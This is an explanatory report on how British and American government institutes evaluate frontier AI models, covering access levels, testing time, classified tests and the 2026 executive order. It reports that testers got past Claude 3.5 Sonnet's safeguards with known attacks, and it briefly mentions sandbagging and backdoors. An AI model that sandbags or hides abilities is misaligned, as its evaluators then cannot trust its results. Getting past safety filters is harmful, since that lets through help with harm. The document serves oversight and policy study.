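# How governments test frontier AI models: the access, compute and secure infrastructure they need to match developers

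## What a government evaluator needs in order to match a developer

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. A model's core is its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge and without its safeguards. Some companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, which lets outside software send text to the model and get text back.

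Before releasing a new model, developers run pre-deployment evaluations to test whether it could do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Governments have set up institutes to run their own tests, partly because a company testing its own product is also under pressure from its launch date and competitors.

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with over 100 technical staff, substantial computing resources and "priority access to top models".

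The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI is a small office. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) says AISI has more than three times as many staff and a much larger budget.

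The US names for AI and CAISI have kept changing. US agencies now write "super intelligence" for AI, as NIST does in *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page it revised in September 2026. By October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was calling CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Most of the documents still use the plainer terms "AI" and "CAISI".

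Neither institute is a regulator. Transformer points out that AISI has no direct regulatory powers and that no law obliges American developers or federal agencies to listen to CAISI. Both institutes test what the companies agree to share with them.

### One evaluation, from start to finish

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model can break into a company's network without human help. It has to receive the model, draw out the model's abilities, run the tasks, score the attempts and report the results. The developer's own team does the same work but starts with an advantage at almost every step.

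A developer has many versions of a model: checkpoints saved during training, a "helpful-only" version that never learned to refuse harmful requests, and the finished product with filters on its inputs and outputs. If the institute gets only the finished product, a refusal shows that the safeguards work but very little about what the model could do if someone got around them. Testers therefore ask for a version with reduced safeguards. According to NIST, developers frequently supply CAISI with one.

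Even the right version may change during testing. Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes update the model in the middle of a test, which spoils the earlier results, or quietly swap in a weaker, compressed copy when their servers are busy. Outside evaluators have few ways to notice these changes, while the developer's staff can look them up.

The next requirement is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Asking a model bare questions is a poor test of its hacking ability. The tester writes better prompts, gives the model a command line and other tools, adds software that lets it plan and act in a loop, allows longer runs, and may also train it further on relevant examples. The developer already knows a good deal about which of these methods work. It knows how much dual-use material went into the training data and has seen the results of its own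 tests.

An outsider has to ask for that knowledge or rediscover it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts it into four kinds: training data, deployment plans, internal evaluations and safety measures. Developers can disclose very little of it. OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That was useful, but much less informative than seeing the results.

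An evaluator needs compute and a safe place to run the tasks. A model reads and writes a great deal of text in each attempt at a long task, and the token budget, which caps that text, can determine whether it succeeds. Brundage and colleagues judge that third-party assessors generally have a fraction of the developers' computing budget, staff and specialised tools. They also describe rate limits that slow a test, servers that time out on very large models, and API bugs that appear only after hours of running.

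A government evaluator needs a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep the model's actions away from real systems. Unlike a developer's own sandbox, it must also prevent the developer from watching the tests. Companies often decline to promise that they will not train on evaluation data, and a model's scores are worthless if it has already seen the test questions. The evaluator therefore wants to run the most sensitive tests in its own environment, but the developer would rather not send the model there because it needs to protect the weights.

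Scoring mostly requires judgment. When a model fails to break into a system, an expert has to decide whether the model lacked the skill, the model refused, or a tool crashed. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes on the way to an answer, helps a great deal if the developer shares it, and so does having time to run the task again. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Governments can still recruit some of them, as AISI has done with senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

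A developer's own testers work for the company that decides whether to release the model. An outside evaluator has to report its findings before that decision, and if it wants access to the next model, it has a reason to phrase them gently. A government institute can also face obstacles from its own government. Transformer reported that the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre had no permanent leader and its staff were reporting to the White House. Critics in El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, a longer version of the same story, feared that officials might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry.

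### What governments know that companies don't

Governments have an advantage over developers in their access to secret intelligence. A developer can establish that its model writes a working attack on some piece of software, but it may not be able to judge the result properly without secret information, such as whether a hostile state already has that attack or whether the software also runs on systems that matter for defence. Intelligence about real attackers should also make tests more realistic.

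Both institutes have ways to get such knowledge. NIST says CAISI's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, and that experts from across government advise CAISI through the TRAINS Taskforce. AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director.

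There is disagreement about who should do the testing. Brundage and colleagues want mostly private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep specialists, adapt slowly, and would hold too much power over AI if they did all the checking themselves. But they think the most demanding audits probably require government involvement, partly for access to national security information. Kratsios's testimony shows that the hiring problem is real. Governments might fix it by paying more, but private auditors cannot get access to national security information that way.

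### Why a weak test errs towards reassurance

If the tester gets the model to break into the network under realistic conditions, that shows the model can do it. A failed attempt could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester did not draw it out. Brundage and colleagues make the general point that the worst behaviour an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the worst that the system could do.

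A tester who makes too few attempts can easily miss something a model is able to do. If the model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. When p is 5%, ten attempts all fail about 60% of the time, and the tester needs around 60 attempts to push that below 5%. A tester with a rate limit and a short deadline may not make that many, though a patient attacker with a budget will.

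But more attempts help only if the test is set up properly. With a bad prompt or a missing tool, p can be close to zero in the test and much higher in real use, and no number of repetitions will reveal the higher value. The same is true if the model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately underperforms when it detects a test.

Charnock and colleagues point out that a hurried evaluator can also overestimate how dangerous a model is, and that more time and context reduce false alarms as well as missed dangers. Overestimates are more likely to be corrected, however, because a developer told that its model is dangerous has good reason to check and contest the result, while nobody at the company has much reason to contest a reassuring one.

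### Black box, grey box, white box

Evaluators describe depth of access by how much of the model's internals they can see. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals or settings, such as log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible next piece of text. White-box access gives them the whole model, including its weights, architecture and activations, which are the internal values it computes as it runs.

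Each step up in access lets a tester do something specific. With log-probabilities, a tester can see how close the model came to an answer, at least on short questions, whereas a black-box tester would have to sample many times and count. Fine-tuning, or further training on the tester's own data, can bring out abilities that prompting does not reveal. With activations and gradients (which show how changing a weight would change the output), a tester can search for hidden behaviour directly.

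Researchers disagree about where black-box access ends and grey-box access begins. Charnock and colleagues treat access to the chain of thought as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues treat it as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues also have a fourth category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, internal documents, helpful-only versions of the model and the ability to fine-tune. When a company says that it gave an evaluator "grey-box access", it is worth asking exactly what that included.

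Charnock and colleagues bundle access, information and time into three access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Where the authors would use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries, training checkpoints, helpful-only version, chain of thought, filters on or off | System prompt and tools, topics in the training data, the company's assertions about its own tests, outline and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and models that pose low risk |
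| AL2 | Fine-tuning, sampling settings, log-probabilities, responses of the filters | Tool configurations and run settings, detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Releases with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Activations and gradients, custom training objectives, direct access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, design of the agent software, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that hang on the result |

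At AL1, testers can only sample from the model, which can offer basic assurance but will probably catch only obvious problems. At AL2, they can design targeted tests and stress-test the safeguards. The authors consider this level clearly within reach because they think it unlikely to pose significant security risks, and they expect existing protections, such as controlled APIs and non-disclosure agreements, to deal with those that remain. They call AL2 the current state of the art because developers have at some point given outsiders most of its parts. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have shared several versions of their safety filters with AISI and CAISI. AL3 should give the most accurate results, but it needs more time because its methods are experimental and the evaluator has far more to read. As of January 2026, the authors knew of no external evaluator who had tried white-box methods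 on a closed model.

They matched the three levels to wording in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is also the source of the 20 business days. They worked from public information, so they may have missed private arrangements that went further.

Evaluators had been getting days of access rather than weeks. In the paper's examples, from 2025, AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the external testers of Claude Sonnet 4 had one week. One week is about a quarter of the minimum for the lowest level. According to the paper, testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, build software suited to the particular model or re-run failed tests, so they fall back on tools they already have.

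Developers have legitimate reasons to limit how long and how deeply outsiders test their models. Long tests tie up staff and can delay a launch. The model may also change so much over 20 business days that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. Deep access carries risks too, since an outsider can work out parts of a model's architecture from log-probabilities alone. But white-box testing does not always require the developer to hand over a copy of the weights. The developer can instead expose activations or fine-tuning through a controlled API, or have the testers work on its premises.

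A company can partly make up for providing less of some of these things by providing more of others. For example, log-probabilities make a short test more informative, because the tester needs fewer samples. But a large set of internal documents is nearly useless to an evaluator who has only four days. Some faults, such as backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a secret trigger), are very hard to find from outside, however much the evaluator has read about the training data.

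### Three things "equal footing" could mean

People who want governments to test "on an equal footing" with developers may be asking for equal inputs, equal test quality or equal confidence in the result, and in practice a government can have one without the others.

Equal inputs means that the evaluator can run any test the developer could run, with comparable access, information, time, compute and security. The access levels above measure most of this. Brundage and colleagues set a similar target for outside auditors, who would have access comparable to that of trusted internal engineers. In January 2026, they found that most evaluators had little more access than the public.

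Matching the quality of a developer's testing depends on how the evaluator uses its inputs. An institute could have everything the developer has and still waste it because it lacks skilled people. An institute can also do better than its inputs would suggest. For example, Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models both list vulnerabilities that AISI found.

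Equal confidence is the hardest to achieve, because an outsider needs more evidence than an insider to be equally sure. The developer knows which models it trained and which results it left out, while the outsider has to check or take the company's word. Brundage and colleagues built a scale for how confident an outsider can be, the AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which applies to audits of a company's practices as well as its models.

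At AAL-1, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months testing one system through an API, and largely take the company's statements at face value. They can miss abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and they will miss deliberate concealment. At AAL-2, they work for months at least, with grey-box access and staff interviews, and repeat a sample of the company's own tests. They should catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but not a secret training run. At AAL-3, they oversee the company continuously for years with white-box access to every model, which is enough to expose most concealment. AAL-4 is for a company that might cheat at every opportunity, and relies on signed proofs from the hardware and unannounced inspections.

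The authors estimated, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was achievable, AAL-3 was very difficult at best, and AAL-4 was infeasible.

From here on, equal footing means that the evaluator and the developer have equal inputs. This is a lower bar than equal confidence, and it doesn't guarantee a good test. But one can check it, because model versions, dates and computing budgets leave records, while outsiders mostly have to take the quality of an unpublished test on trust.

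## The first joint British and American tests, 2024 to 2025

AISI was already testing unreleased models when the US government made its first agreements for access. In June 2024, AISI tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. In the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a critic guessed that Anthropic had given AISI the shallowest possible access, since the company would have mentioned anything deeper. The lack of a mention is weak evidence, but Anthropic's model card also described its techniques for getting the model to answer without refusing as internal, which suggests that AISI may not have had them. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

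On 29 August 2024, the US institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, work with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with AISI. The memoranda were not legally binding, according to Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted a growing push for regulation, including a controversial AI bill in California. This push probably helped bring about the agreements, because it gave the companies a reason to show that voluntary cooperation could work.

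NIST did not announce a minimum testing time or a rule about which version of a model the companies would supply. The public could not check whether the memoranda contained either.

### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The institutes first tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and then OpenAI's o1, which came out on 5 December. They called the tests joint, but each institute ran its own and compared findings with the other, as MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) pointed out.

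For the cyber and software tests, the institutes ran the model as an agent that used tools in a sandbox until it finished the task or ran out of messages. In the cyber tasks, the model had to find a "flag", usually a random string of text hidden in a target system. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. AISI graded its 47 cyber tasks by the skill level they required. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, while a "cybersecurity apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience.

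The figures below come from the Sonnet report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) and the o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). The best score among the comparison models is in brackets.

| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Version supplied | Pre-release version, plus a helpful-only version for the US institute | Early version without the full safeguards and with faults in tool use |
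| Time allowed | "Limited period", no number of days | "Limited period", no number of days |
| US cyber test, 40 public tasks | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| British cyber test, non-expert tasks | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| British cyber test, apprentice tasks | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US test of improving machine-learning models | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| British software engineering tasks | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
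| British general reasoning tasks | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |
| Biology | US results only | US results only |
| Safeguards | Both institutes got past them | Not tested |

In one summary, the institutes report that o1 scored 46% on the apprentice tasks, but their detailed results and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both give 36%.

Sonnet did better than the comparison models at general reasoning and was roughly level with the best of them at hacking. The US institute tested biology with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, Sonnet scored well below human experts on every set except the one about reading tables. It slightly outscored the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only when the testers gave it software for analysing genetic data.

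Both institutes got Sonnet to answer most of the harmful requests they tried, largely with known attacks. AISI judged that the model's safeguards would not reliably stop a determined attacker. Both institutes added that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' systems.

Anthropic had also given the US institute a helpful-only version of Sonnet, but in the published tests the institute used it to grade answers. An ordinary model might refuse to read and grade a dangerous response, so the helpful-only version was used to score how useful each response would be to someone with bad intentions. Staff checked its scores against 50 responses they had graded by hand. The institutes published no capability scores for this version. That may not have mattered much for questions about routine laboratory work, which a model has little reason to refuse. But the US institute did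 not ask openly dangerous questions, such as ones about biological weapons, for which testing a helpful-only version would have been most informative.

OpenAI supplied an early version of o1 that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release, which may be why the institutes did not test safeguards this time. This version also made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output, so the testers rewrote their prompts and added ways for the agent to recover from errors. Even so, o1 solved every public hacking challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. NIST concluded that o1 performed largely on par with the other models apart from those cryptography tasks.

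That assessment may understate the capabilities of the public version of o1. One family of AISI tasks requires the model to give a correct answer using external tools that may contain bugs. OpenAI's earlier o1-preview succeeded in 73% of attempts, while the tested version of o1 succeeded in 24%. US AISI and UK AISI don't explain the gap, but trouble with tool calls seems a more likely cause than a large drop in capability. They warned that a version better optimised for tool use might score higher, and made no claims about any other version of o1.

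OpenAI and Anthropic received the findings before they released the models. The public got the findings four weeks after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), its safety report for the launch, mentions that the institutes tested "a version of" o1 but leaves out the results.

### What the testers could not do

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* called the findings preliminary because the testers had limited time and resources. The technical reports give several examples of these limits. In the Sonnet exercise, AISI ran some software tasks fewer times than intended and could not always tell whether the model or the test equipment had failed. It found a few severe errors in its cyber setup only after running the full set of tasks, and fixing them raised the scores. With o1, AISI said it lacked the time to estimate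 the upper limit of the model's abilities.

Cost also limited the testing. o1 matched human experts on 33 questions about molecular cloning when the US institute had it answer each question 20 times and took the most common answer. The institute did not try this on its 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences because it would have cost too much. Both institutes also spent far less on each task than paying a person to do it would cost, and warned that a user who spent more might get better results from the models.

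Sonnet appears in both reports, first as the model under test and a month later as a comparison for o1, so comparing its scores gives some idea of how much they depended on the setup. Its score fell from 57% to 49% on the US machine-learning tasks and rose from 36% to 46% on AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks. Anthropic had released Sonnet in the meantime, and the released version may have differed slightly from the one tested earlier. The US institute had also raised its limit from 60 messages to 100 and doubled the number of attempts, and AISI now counted 13 apprentice tasks instead of 14. With so few tasks, solving one more adds at least seven percentage points, so o1's apprentice-level score, ten points below Sonnet's, is weak evidence that o1 was worse at hacking.

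Better access would have fixed only some of this. Most of AISI's cyber tasks were at non-expert or apprentice level, a few were harder, and none required the skills of a state attacker. AISI also tried only one agent design for the cyber tests. A full copy of the weights would not have changed the tasks or the agent. To measure a stronger model, AISI needed harder tasks, which it could work on without the developers' help, and more time to develop its methods.

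The institutes had help from other parts of government. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of o1's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. Britain's Home Office helped AISI write a private set of requests for assistance with crimes, which AISI used to test Sonnet's safeguards.

### Continuing access in 2025

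By September 2025, the companies said they were working more closely with the British and American testers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how initial consultations grew into access at various stages of a model's development. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar voluntary work, including work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user.

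In 2024, the institutes mostly measured what models could do, but by 2025 they were also helping the companies find and fix weaknesses. UK AISI said its safeguard work was meant to help governments understand the risks and help developers make their systems more secure.

Unlike ordinary customers, the testers got model versions with reduced safeguards, prototypes of new safeguards, internal documentation and repeated contact with the engineers.

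A version of the model with reduced safeguards shows testers what the model itself can do. Charnock and colleagues explain that it also lets testers estimate how much protection the filters provide. Switching off one layer of protection can also expose a weakness in another. If an outer filter blocks an attack, testers who cannot remove that filter cannot learn whether the next layer would have stopped it.

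Testers with access to a prototype can find a flaw while the company can still redesign the safeguard. After launch, the company is more likely to patch only the particular attack.

Internal documentation spares testers some trial and error. Charnock and colleagues add that outsiders who can see a company's own test results and methods may notice its blind spots.

Regular contact with engineers helps when a result looks odd, because someone who knows the system can say whether the model or the test has gone wrong. AISI could have used that help when sorting out failed attempts in the Sonnet exercise. Contact also lets the company fix a flaw and ask the same testers to attack the fix.

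NIST (2025) reported that CAISI, in partnership with AISI, had identified security issues in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that both companies had made concrete improvements as a result. These changes are good evidence that the work was useful. It is hard to judge from these accounts how secure the systems were afterwards, because they come from the organisations that took part, and a company can choose which flaws to write about and wait until it has fixed them.

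### Whether deeper access explains the findings

In *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a law firm's summary of the work, Whittaker noted that AISI had highlighted the deep access developers provided. This access plausibly produced the better findings, given what each kind of access lets a tester do, but the 2025 work had no comparison group of equally skilled testers with only ordinary access to the same systems.

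The testers also had more time with the companies' systems, more contact with their staff and, by 2025, a year of experience with the same two developers. They were looking for different things, too. The kind of test, rather than access, may largely explain why some results were benchmark scores and others were flaws that led to repairs, which sound like better findings.

In 2024, both institutes got past Sonnet's safeguards with mostly familiar attacks, without a prototype or an internal manual. This is some evidence that testers can find flaws without deep access. Deep access probably matters more once the obvious attacks stop working. If safeguards improved between 2024 and 2025, testers may have needed the extra access just to keep finding flaws.

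Testing time did not increase in every case. AISI had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, though its familiarity with Anthropic's earlier systems may have made those days more productive.

To find out how much the internal material helps, a company could give two equally skilled teams the same system and the same number of days, show the material to only one team, and count the serious flaws each finds. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to believe that the testers' access as a whole helped, but it is unclear which part helped most. The distinction matters less for putting outside testers on an equal footing with the developer's own, who have all of that access.

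### Why companies limit access

A company that shows outsiders how its safeguards work also gives them information about how to defeat those safeguards, a risk Charnock and colleagues take seriously. Evaluators who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learn what harmful things it can do and where its protection is weak, and an attacker could use that knowledge if it leaked. A dishonest evaluator could also use a helpful-only version to carry out a cyberattack.

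Companies also have trade secrets to protect. An evaluator who works with several developers may accidentally pass know-how from one to another. This concern applies to AISI and CAISI, which both test models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already let outsiders inspect sensitive material. Companies can give inspectors accounts that expire automatically, log every file they open, and limit their access to what their role requires. For the most sensitive material, companies can screen inspectors and have them read documents in a supervised room. These measures should work well for documents and source code, but they do less to protect against an evaluator who remembers how to get past a filter and could tell others. Non-disclosure agreements prohibit such leaks, but companies can use them to punish a leak only after it has happened.

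All this takes staff time, and the authors accept that a company may lack people with the right experience or need them elsewhere. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate everything from the beginning.

Launch dates are harder to deal with, because a coordinator cannot add days to the schedule. Testing early can mean testing an unfinished model, as with o1, and testing late can delay the release. Continuing access partly solves this, because testers can build their tools and learn the system on early versions, then use the last days before launch to check what has changed. It works worst when the final model is a big step up from those versions, which is when a government would most want a thorough test.

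Charnock and colleagues also argue that companies often volunteer for outside assessments, so the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks. That suggests companies find the access they already give worthwhile, but it doesn't show that they would gain from giving more. Under the 2024 memoranda, which CAISI renegotiated in 2026, a company could decline to give deeper access if it thought the drawbacks were too great.

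## Classified testing in the United States, 2026

The US institute could publish its 2024 scores because its hacking puzzles were already public and its biology questions covered routine laboratory work. A government can't be as open about a test of whether a model helps someone design a nuclear weapon. The questions would reveal what the government knows and worries about, and the answer key would contain the information it wants to keep from spreading.

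### Why some tests have to be secret

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, is an early example. From April 2024, NNSA specialists questioned Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment to see whether it would provide dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic could not have done this properly by itself, because its staff lacked the secret knowledge needed to reliably tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. US law can also treat information about weapon design as classified from the moment it exists, so a correct answer might itself have been classified.

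Anthropic and NNSA did not publish the results. But in August 2025, Anthropic described how NNSA had given it a list of warning signs, written at a level of classification that the company's staff could see. The list let Anthropic act on secret knowledge without being given the secrets themselves. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear topics from harmless ones, and reported that the classifier was about 96% accurate in preliminary tests.

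Hacking tests raise a similar problem. Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks, knows of an unpatched flaw in widely used software and wants to see whether a model can find it. Anyone who saw the question would learn where to look for the flaw, and a successful answer would be a working attack. A foreign intelligence service could guess from the score alone how long such flaws were likely to stay hidden.

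Secrecy also keeps test questions out of a model's training data, but evaluators can do that without classification by keeping the questions private, as AISI did with the set it wrote with the Home Office.

Once a test is classified, everyone who writes the questions, runs them or marks the answers needs a security clearance. They have to work in rooms and on computer networks that the government has accredited for secret material. Testers can't send questions to the developer's API, because the questions would leave the secure network. Instead, either the developer installs a copy of the weights on hardware inside the facility, or a company runs the model in a data centre approved for secret work and the testers connect to it.

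When testers run a local copy of the model, the developer can't watch the tests, but it has to trust the government to guard the weights. The chips in the building also limit how many tokens the testers can use. A classified data centre may have more chips, but someone still has to move the unreleased model into it and install a new copy each time the developer changes the model.

Testers also lose much of their contact with the developer's engineers, which had helped CAISI and AISI in 2025. An engineer without a clearance can't read the transcript of a failed secret test or help explain the failure. A company can get some staff cleared, but that usually takes months. In a classified test, a government can ask questions that the developer can't, but it may find it harder to draw out the model's full ability, so a reassuring result deserves extra caution.

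Classified testing may become somewhat easier in practice as agencies adopt frontier models for their own work. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If agencies run the models on secret networks every day, testers could share the hardware.

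### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

The Commerce Department asked CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks when it renamed the institute in June 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. By May 2026, CAISI's agreements with developers also supported testing in classified environments. On 5 May, NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers to five, including OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST also said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

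Classified tests depend on the model versions with reduced safeguards that developers often give CAISI, because a model trained to refuse questions about weapons will probably refuse classified questions about them too.

NIST did not say how many of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations were classified, how long each one lasted or how many took place before the model's release. The total is therefore little help in judging whether any one test was as thorough as the developer's own.

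CAISI is a small civilian office and probably can't staff classified tests alone. According to NIST, evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests as well as advise CAISI through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. An agency such as NNSA already has cleared experts and accredited rooms, which would be slow and expensive for CAISI to build up itself.

The arrangement also suited developers, because the commerce secretary had made CAISI their main government contact for testing. A month later, the president chose other agencies to lead cyber testing.

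### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House had planned a signing ceremony for 21 May but postponed it over concerns that the order could hurt American competitiveness. An earlier version proposed a 90-day review period, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The signed version cut the period to 30 days.

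Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified test and design a voluntary framework for access. They had to consult NIST, among others. The order does not mention CAISI.

Clause (a) requires the agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Such a determination "shall be made by the Director of NSA", who must consult the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the defence department. NIST helps to design the process but is not on the list of those to be consulted.

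The "determination" in clause (a) could mean choosing the threshold, deciding which models cross it, or both. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no guarantee of learning how its model did or why.

The clause also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could be dangerously good at biology and never become a covered frontier model. For biological and nuclear risks, the government still depends on agreements like CAISI's.

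Under the voluntary framework described in clause (b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The Congressional Research Service gives companies that run critical infrastructure as an example. These companies get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen their own defences.

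The 30 days are a maximum and come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 working days, about the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend for any test. The 90-day draft would have allowed about 64 working days. Even so, a full 30 days would be a large improvement on the few days AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

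The same clause makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These protect the developer against leaks by officials and theft from government systems. Limits on use could be important because an agency that hacks foreign networks might want to keep using a model it received for testing. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and data on cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers. The order leaves the specific rules to the framework.

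Under clause (c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. A developer may decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service lists three ways the review could miss risks: major developers may stay out, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find them.

The order does not specify whether "access" includes a version with reduced safeguards, the weights, the chain of thought or the company's own test results. Access through an ordinary API with every filter on would fit the wording. This is the order's largest gap if government testers are to be on an equal footing with developers. The order also provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have to build the benchmark.

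### How voluntary the access is

The government has other ways to put pressure on a developer. In June 2026, it placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which in effect took them off the market. It then worked with the company on the models' security before they became available again, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The government also worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 launched on 9 July, and later that month Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

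The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* identifies other sources of pressure, including government purchasing, research funding and classified contracts. "Licensing" is too strong a word if it means that the law requires permission, but a company that has seen the government take a competitor's models off the market has a strong reason to volunteer.

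This pressure helps American testers get a model. It helps less with getting the right version, enough time and enough information, unless the officials applying the pressure know what to ask for.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, the White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline. It would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The order had classified the benchmarking process but not the framework, so policymakers and other observers expected to see it. A White House official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

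Officials went through the framework with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies that were not invited did not know what it contained. It was also unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. This became more pressing in September, when AISI did not get access to some new models.

A few details leaked. Campus Technology, relying partly on Politico's reporting, said that the framework covered closed models with the strongest cyber capabilities but not open models. The White House also agreed to the three companies' request to keep running A/B tests during development without government interference. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. Depending on how the framework defines a release, these tests could give some users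 a version that government testers had not seen.

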